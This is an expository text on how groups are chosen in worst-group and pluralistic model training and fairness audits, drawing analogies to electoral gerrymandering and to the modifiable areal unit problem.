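The available data often determine the choice of partition. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared training on the minimum, maximum and average reward across groups. It used 2,554 questions from international opinion surveys and treated each country as a group. The dataset gives only the share of people in each country who chose each answer, so it cannot be regrouped by age.

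### One policy for overlapping groups

The country and age groupings conflict in this example only because everyone receives the same answer. Suppose the model knows each user's country and age, and gives the formal answer to older people in X and the informal answer to everyone else. Average satisfaction is then 0.85 in X, 0.7 in Y, 0.9 among younger people and 0.65 among older people. Each of these groups is at least as satisfied as it would be if everyone received the answer that group prefers.

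Brodkey and colleagues developed an algorithm that aims for this result with any list of overlapping groups. It applies the idea of multi-group learning to preferences, comparing each group with its own best response instead of with the other groups. They measure success by distortion:

$$\text{distortion of group } k=\frac{\text{satisfaction with the best fixed choice for group } k}{\text{satisfaction of group } k \text{ with the policy}}.$$

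A fixed choice gives every user the same answer, or picks among the answers with the same probabilities for every user. A distortion of 1 means the policy does as well for a group as that group's best fixed choice, and a higher number is worse. In the example, the policy that uses country and age has a distortion of 1 or less for all four groups. With the best single mixture of the two answers, at least one group would have a distortion of about 1.15.

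As in multi-group learning, a separate policy for each group cannot work because the groups overlap, and a separate policy for each combination of groups could require up to $2^K$ policies for K groups. The algorithm instead keeps one set of answer probabilities, called a specialist, for each named group. When a user arrives, it combines the specialists for all the user's groups, and the user compares two answers. It then updates each of those specialists and gives more influence to those that would have done better than the combination. The final policy averages the combinations from all rounds.

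Each person has to make only one comparison. The number of comparisons required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share, so halving that share doubles the number of people needed in the whole sample.

The guarantee depends on how reliably people choose the answer they like more, which the researchers describe with a number β. With enough data, each group's distortion is at most

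$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}.$$

This bound is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.07 for β = 4. It gets weaker as people become more consistent, because a person who always picks the favorite reveals nothing about how strong the preference is. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the bound in the worst case. They also prove that distortion approaches 1 when nearly all members of a group share a favorite answer that the policy may give. This second result supports grouping people by what they want, which may not match their country or age.

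The researchers tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. They named six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group, measured on people outside the training data.

| Method | Worst-group distortion |
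|---|---|
| New algorithm with six groups | 1.08 |
| Same algorithm with everyone as one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 |
| Random coffee | 1.12 |

Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method, looks for one policy that no alternative beats in comparisons across the whole population. The drop from 1.25 to 1.08 is the best evidence that the groups matter, since the algorithm was the same in both cases. Serving a random coffee was also better for the worst-served group than either method that learned one policy for everyone. Those methods raised average satisfaction partly at the expense of some groups.

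In these simulations people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case for which the theory gives no guarantee. The results were similar when choices were less consistent (1.09 against 1.27 at β = 4). In a second experiment, a language model played the role of people with different backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 with the new algorithm and 1.36 with Nash learning.

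The algorithm needs the groups to be defined beforehand, and it needs data on each person's memberships both in training and in use. A chatbot might get this data from a user's settings or saved conversations, but many people would not want it to use their age or gender. Someone also needs the authority to name the groups, and a group that nobody names has no guarantee of its own. In the coffee study, the researchers picked the groups by judgment after looking at about a tenth of the ratings, and deliberately included some whose tastes differed from the average. Groups picked without looking at any ratings might have produced a smaller gain. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than writing an answer to an arbitrary question.

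### Groups that move during training

A computer can check the answers to mathematical problems, so developers can train a model on these problems by reinforcement learning without human ratings. The standard method samples problems uniformly and has the model attempt each one the same number of times. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, instead group the problems by how often the model currently solves them.

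For each problem, the algorithm records whether at least one of eight attempts was correct and averages the recent records. It then sorts the problems into bins by this average, such as 0% to 10%. A problem moves to another bin only when its average crosses the boundary by a set margin, so that chance variation doesn't move it back and forth. A version of group DRO then gives more weight to bins with a high average loss.

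A second version leaves the weights unchanged and varies the number of attempts per problem between bins, keeping the average fixed. In theory, a bin whose training signal has four times the variance of another's should get about twice as many attempts per problem.

The model learns from differences between its attempts at the same problem, so a problem that it always or never solves provides no signal. Four attempts include both right and wrong answers about 88% of the time if each has a 50% chance of success, but only about 19% of the time if each has a 5% chance. Both versions shifted effort toward problems the model solved only some of the time.

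Panaganti and colleagues trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,000 problems. The new weights raised the share of test problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by an average of 10.6% over the standard method, and the new allocation of attempts raised it by an average of 10.1%. These are relative gains, so a model that solved half of the problems with the standard method would solve about 55%.

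With such bins, the worst bin may look just as bad at the end of training as at the beginning, because problems leave it when the model learns to solve them. Suppose the lowest bin holds 100 problems and the model solves each of them 5% of the time. After some training, it solves 40 of them half the time, and those problems move to a higher bin. The other 60 stay at 5%, so the lowest bin's success rate is still 5%, although the average for the original 100 has risen to 23%. With a fixed group, developers can follow the same problems through training and see this improvement.

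The protection also differs, because geometry problems, or problems written in Swahili, may be scattered over all the bins, and the objective never computes an average for them. The method resembles CVaR in this respect and has a similar weakness with wrong labels, because a problem with an incorrect answer key will stay in the lowest bin however good the model becomes.

Moving bins are a sensible choice for a developer who wants a model to improve quickly, because they adapt to what the model can learn next, but a poor one for anyone who has promised that the model will work equally well in every language. As in much of the work on text domains, the reported gains also combine the effects of the bins and of the new weights or attempts. To separate these effects, researchers could keep the weighting rule and replace the difficulty bins with topics, languages or random groups of the same sizes.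 Scoring each model on every topic and language would show whether any of them improve too little while overall progress is faster.

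## Who should draw the groups, and what electoral districting teaches

Politicians have long redrawn electoral districts to win more seats with the same votes, a practice known as gerrymandering. Suppose a town has 25 voters, 10 for the Blue party and 15 for the Red party, and must form five districts of five neighbors each. The party with more votes in a district wins its seat. The first column of the table shows where each party's voters live, and the others show three ways to assign them to districts 1 to 5.

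| Voters | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B B R R R | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 1 1 1 1 5 |
| B B R R R | 2 2 2 2 2 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 1 2 2 2 5 |
| B B R R R | 3 3 3 3 3 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 2 2 4 4 5 |
| B B R R R | 4 4 4 4 4 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 3 4 4 4 5 |
| B B R R R | 5 5 5 5 5 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 3 3 3 3 5 |

Map 1 gives Blue no seats, because Blue has only two of the five voters in each district. Map 2 gives it two seats, both by 5 votes to 0. Map 3 gives it three seats, each by 3 votes to 2, so a party with 40% of the votes wins most of the seats.

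Map 1 is an example of cracking, which means spreading a party's voters so thinly that they lose everywhere. The opposite tactic, packing, concentrates them in a few districts that they win by more votes than they need. Map 2 packs Blue's voters. Three votes would have been enough in each of Blue's districts, so four votes go to waste.

A map can produce a lopsided result even if no one manipulated it. In *All Politics is Local*, Ko, Taylor and colleagues (2022) distinguish artificial gerrymandering from natural gerrymandering, in which where voters live rules out a fairer result. If every neighborhood had two Blue voters and three Red ones, no sensible map could give Blue a seat.

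### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers have the same difficulty with any statistic averaged over areas, and they call it the modifiable areal unit problem. According to *Position*, a paper on fairness between places (Saxena, Horn and colleagues, 2024), researchers identified the problem in 1934 and named it in 1979. The results can change when the areas become larger or smaller, which is called the scale effect, or when the areas stay the same size but their boundaries move, which is called the zoning effect.

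Both effects appear in the town if each B is a patient whom a model misdiagnoses. The error rate is 40% for the whole town but 100% in two of the five columns, which shows the scale effect. The rows are the same size as the columns, but every row has an error rate of 40%, which shows the zoning effect.

Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) faced the problem in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, which looks for unfairness toward people who regularly visit the same combination of places. In their example, a model approves loans for 40% of the people who visit a certain place of worship, discount supermarket and residential block, compared with 60% of everyone else. If 100 people fit this pattern and larger map cells add 300 others who are approved at the 60% rate, the group's approval rate rises to 55% and most of the gap disappears. The researchers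 therefore repeat the search on several grids with different cell sizes and alignments. In tests on thousands of synthetic datasets, the method detected unfairness effectively, but how precisely it located the places depended on the grid.

Another response is to draw no areas at all. *B-Fair* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) compares individuals with similar qualifications and treats the share of a protected group as a surface that varies smoothly across the map. This makes the result less sensitive to boundaries, but someone still has to decide which qualifications make two people comparable.

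### Where the analogy fails

The same three maps give different results for elections and for worst-group training. In the last column, each B again stands for a misdiagnosed patient.

| | Seats for Blue | Error rate in the worst district |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Map 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Map 3 | 3 | 60% |

Cracking, as in Map 1, hurts both groups. Blue's voters win no seat, and the misdiagnosed patients go unnoticed because no district has a higher loss than another. Packing hurts voters by wasting their votes, but it helps patients by producing a group with a very high loss, which then gets most of the weight in training. The Blue party would therefore prefer Map 3, while the patients would prefer Map 2.

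More weight helps the patients only if the model can learn to diagnose them better. Improving a group's statistics can also burden its members. *Individual and group fairness in geographical partitioning* (2025) divides a region among facilities so that a minority makes up a fair share of the people at each one. In its example, some members of that minority would have to travel much farther.

Electoral rules also restrict mapmakers in ways that have no counterpart in training. For example, districts must be connected. A five-by-five grid can be divided into five districts of equal size in about 5.2 trillion ways, but only 4,006 of them keep every district connected. A developer who can combine any recorded attributes to form groups has far more freedom than a mapmaker.

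Districts must also have roughly equal populations, so a handful of voters cannot have their own seat, whereas a training group can be any size. A patient can also belong to many groups at once, while a voter belongs to only one district. A developer could therefore train on the town's rows and columns together, and errors that are hidden when patients are grouped by row would show up in the columns. So people who disagree about where to draw the lines don't always have to choose one partition.

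### Who gains from the lines

A developer who wants a good score gains from a partition that hides the model's failures. In the earlier clinic example, the worst-group error of Model S was 24% when patients were split by clinic and 38% when they were split by age. A developer who had already chosen S could report only the 24%.

In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) compare the selective choice of groups to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives the result they want. They examined a model of medical care use with 134 yes-or-no attributes. If none of the attributes made a difference, about seven would still show a statistically significant gap at the usual 5% level. Someone could then make the model look unfair by reporting only those seven, or fair by reporting only the others.

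The usual remedy is to widen the margin of error as the number of tests grows, but a developer can exploit this too, by testing dozens of irrelevant attributes to hide a real disparity. Meding and Hagendorff found a racial gap of 12.1 percentage points in the share of positive cases that the model identified. When race was the only attribute tested, the confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 23.8 points, so the gap was significant. After correction for all 134 attributes, the interval ran from −9.3 to 33.4 points, and the gap was no longer significant.

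Some people redraw groups with good intentions after seeing the results. *Fair Spatial Indexing* (2023) trains a model and then uses its scores to redraw neighborhoods, so that predicted probabilities match actual outcomes more closely within each one. It also proves that the weighted average mismatch over any set of neighborhoods is at least as large as the mismatch for the whole population. Merging everyone into one area therefore gives the lowest possible mismatch, as with the refinement rule. Residents of a badly served street gain nothing if a new boundary only averages the model's errors on them with its errors on their neighbors.

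A small group that is hard to predict can also benefit from how the groups are drawn, because it can receive most of the training weight. In the earlier example, group DRO chose Model U over Model V, although U was only one percentage point better on the hard group and 19 points worse on the easy one. If the hard group has 100 of 10,000 patients, that choice means one fewer error in the hard group and 1,881 more in the easy group. Using excess loss or capping each group's weight can limit this.

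The same mechanism appears in a method for mapping crops from satellite images. *Fairness by “Where”* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2022) sets a separate learning rate for each area, which controls how strongly its examples change the model. Areas that score at or above the expected level get a rate of zero. If four areas fall short by 0.20, 0.12, 0.04 and 0, their rates are full, half, zero and zero. Anyone who could draw a boundary around the most difficult fields would direct the training toward them. Overall accuracy did not suffer in this experiment, so capture is a risk of the method that Xie and colleagues did not observe.

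### Candidates for the job

Developers have the best view of a model's errors and can change the groups within days. They can also use groups that no legislature would think of, such as X-rays that show a pacemaker but no disease. But they benefit from a partition that makes their model look good, and Meding and Hagendorff point out that outsiders can hardly detect manipulation in a proprietary system. Even developers who don't want to mislead anyone may choose groups for convenience, as when *WILDS* merged several religions.

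Legislators and courts can impose a list of groups that a company may not change, and they can extend it. Saxena and colleagues cite *Bostock v. Clayton County*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the ban on sex discrimination in employment covers sexual orientation and gender identity. But courts can be slow. *Bostock* came 56 years after Congress passed the ban, and in *DeGraffenreid* a court had earlier refused to recognize Black women as a class. Legislatures can be slow too. An Illinois bill to stop insurers from using zip codes, which are often a proxy for race, failed, and a state representative introduced another in 2023.

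A national list also fits poorly when people in many countries use the same model. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) argue in *Qistas* that translated fairness tests carry American categories into societies where they do not apply. Their test compares how language models treat people from different Iraqi regions and religious communities. For instance, it would check whether a model describes a job applicant from Nineveh in as much depth as one from Basra.

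People affected by a model may know about distinctions that neither lawyers nor engineers have considered. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people without AI training to define fairness for a credit-rating model. Participants could mark any feature's values as protected or unprotected and combine several features. One participant measured how often the model approved creditworthy foreign workers who had paid late in the past. The law might recognize being a foreign worker as a disadvantage, but it would probably ignore a history of late payment.

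The study is better evidence that people can draw such groups than that they would agree on them. Participants worked separately for about 95 minutes each, so nobody had to reconcile the 18 sets of criteria, and researchers helped turn their ideas into formulas. A university recruited the participants, whose average age was 31, and they may not resemble the people lenders reject most often. In a related study, *I think this is fair* (2025), two participants wanted a more objective way to group people. Affected people also cannot be expected to spot a hidden cause such as a pacemaker, because they see only the decisions in their own cases.

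Outside auditors can compare many systems and have less reason to favor any of them. New York City already requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have had an independent bias audit within the past year and to publish a summary. But such laws give little guidance on how to judge the evidence, as Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*. An auditor who depends on the company for fees and data also has a reason to accept its choice of groups. And statistical skill gives auditors no special authority to decide which people have a claim to protection.

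In their protocol, a regulator works with experts and affected people to decide who counts as comparable. The regulator also decides how much regional variation is legitimate, and the auditor only calculates and reports. Worst-group training allows a further division of roles, because the groups that work best in training may differ from the groups people care about. A developer could train on whatever partition worked best, as long as someone else chose the groups for evaluation. This would still use the developer's technical knowledge, but would remove the easiest way to improve a score without improving the model.

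### Rules fixed before the results

People who disagree about what makes a districting plan fair usually accept a few basic rules, which Ko and colleagues list as equal populations, connected districts and compact shapes. Such rules limit manipulation, but Gurnee and Shmoys (2021), in *Fairmandering*, argue that compactness and fairness are separate, so a neutral rule does not guarantee a fair map. A comparable rule for training might be "use every official category with at least 1,000 people". This rule looks impartial, but it would have left the Brazilian patients in Boston grouped with the white patients.

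For worst-group training, a developer would publish the attributes, the cutoffs for age or income, the minimum group size, the rule for merging small groups and the loss function before training any candidate model. Anyone could still add a group later, but would have to label the finding exploratory and confirm it on new data. Meding and Hagendorff recommend similar steps for fairness tests. Requiring developers to publish these choices first is hard to enforce on old data, because a developer may already know from an earlier model which groups do badly.

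Researchers have begun to try this in evaluation. Alseelawi and Aljumaily published their hypotheses, exclusions and planned analysis before running any model. They left out tests of sectarian stereotypes, for example, and explained that they would have to write the stereotypes themselves. They also calculated in advance which differences would be too small to detect. Their first review found faults in 24 of 25 sets of test questions, so writing the rules early also exposed mistakes while they were still easy to fix. They have not yet published results for any model.

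Jafta and colleagues tested advance rules only in simulated cities, which had 800 residents each in the main experiments. Their audit counts pairs of similarly qualified people in which the person from the area with more members of a protected group gets the worse outcome. Even a fair system produces some such pairs by chance, and their number depends on who lives where. With a threshold taken from other cities, the audit wrongly flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems, against a target of 5%. Calculating a separate threshold for each city lowered the rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%.

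The regulator must still choose the scale of legitimate regional variation before seeing the outcomes. A scale that is too coarse makes harmless local differences look like discrimination, while one that is too fine hides real discrimination. Fixing the rules made false accusations rarer, but the method detected only 22.4% of unfair systems in one setting, so a pass was weak evidence of fairness.

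Fixing the partition for worst-group training in this way, with a public record and a penalty for changing it, is still a proposal.

### Independent commissions

Several US states, including California and Michigan, have independent commissions draw their districts. A similar body for machine learning could include affected people, experts in the field where the model will operate, and statisticians. It would see the available attributes and the size of each possible group, but not any model's errors. It would publish a draft, hear objections, and then set the evaluation groups, leaving the training groups to the developer.

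This is a proposal too. The protocol of Jafta and colleagues gives regulators and affected people similar powers, but they have tested only its calculations, not its institutions. Part of the dispute would also shift to who sits on the commission, because a group with no seat may find it harder to get onto the list. A hospital in Boston needs different groups from a lender in Iraq, so one commission could not serve everyone.

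A small trial could show whether the idea is practical. Researchers could ask several independently selected panels to draw groups for the same medical dataset, then compare candidate models under each panel's partition. If the same model performed best under every partition, the panels' disagreements would matter little for choosing a model. Otherwise, the researchers would know which disagreements the public needed to settle.

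### Comparison with many alternatives

To judge a districting plan, researchers often generate thousands of other plans that follow the same rules. One common algorithm repeatedly merges two neighboring districts and splits them again along a random line that keeps the populations balanced. If the official plan gives a party fewer seats than almost all the generated plans, someone may have manipulated it, but if most of them give the party equally few seats, where people live is the likelier explanation.

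An auditor could test a model's reported worst-group error in the same way, by leaving the model unchanged, generating many partitions that the published rules allow, and calculating the worst-group error under each. A reported error of 12% would look suspicious if 950 of 1,000 alternative partitions gave more than 15%.

The alternative partitions would have to use real attributes. If a model errs on 10% of people and the auditor assigns them at random to ten groups of 1,000, the worst group will usually have an error rate between 11% and 12%. A partition with a reported worst-group error rate of 12% would then seem strict, even if a split by age would reveal a group with 30%. In districting, the requirement that districts be connected ties the sampled maps to where people live. Training groups need an equivalent constraint, but nobody has settled what it should be.

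Using such samples to catch a developer who picked a flattering partition is only a proposal, but Xie and colleagues have tried training on many partitions. They divided a farming region in California into grids of up to five rows and five columns, which gave 24 maps. Their method trains on one map at a time and keeps switching maps. The table compares it with ordinary training and with training on a single map. The F1 score measures how well the model identifies crops, and the weighted F1 score counts common crops more heavily. The gap is the average distance between each area's score and the overall average, summed over the 24 maps.

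| Training | Overall weighted F1 | Total gap, weighted | Total gap, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.572 | 1.379 | 0.906 |
| Four vertical strips | 0.576 | 1.356 | 0.627 |
| Four horizontal strips | 0.542 | 1.355 | 0.685 |
| All 24 maps in turn | 0.573 | 1.094 | 0.549 |

Training on one map hardly reduced the total gap by the weighted measure, while training on all 24 reduced it by 21% with no loss of overall accuracy. By the unweighted measure, training on one map produced between 62% and 78% of the improvement. Xie and colleagues tested the method on the 24 maps used for training, so the experiment does not show whether the method would protect areas with other shapes.

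Averaging over many maps can also mislead an auditor. In *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) created two sets of 10,000 decisions. One was fair by design, with every person equally likely to get a good outcome. In the other, the left half of the map had twice as many good outcomes as the right half. The variation between areas, averaged over the maps, was 0.0522 for the fair set and 0.0431 for the unfair one, so the fair set looked less fair. This happened because the people in the fair set were unevenly spread, and areas with few people had extreme results by chance.

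The researchers instead compare outcomes inside and outside each region and ask how often chance would produce such a large difference. In data on mortgage applications to Bank of America, an Iowa area with only five applications, all rejected, had contributed as much to the average variation as any other area. The bank approved 62% of applications overall, so five rejections out of five have a probability of about 0.8%, and a search through thousands of small areas will find many such cases. The new test discounted them and identified a region in California where chance was an unlikely explanation for the difference.

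Ko and colleagues offer a check that needs no sample of typical plans. Voters have a justified complaint if they could form another permitted district in which most people both support their party and currently live in districts it lost. In Map 1, the five Blue voters in the first column have such a complaint. In Map 3, four Red voters near the top have one because they could form a district with the Red voter in the corner. In Map 2, nobody has one. On real election data, they found plans with few or no such complaints that were about as compact as the others.

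For a model, the equivalent complaint would be that a permitted group has a higher error rate than any group the developer reported. Researchers have already tried versions of this in bias bounties and in the automated search that Kearns and colleagues designed against "fairness gerrymandering". For both districts and subgroups, finding every valid complaint is computationally hard, but checking a given complaint is easy. A group that the mapmakers overlooked could then challenge the partition without needing the authority to draw it.
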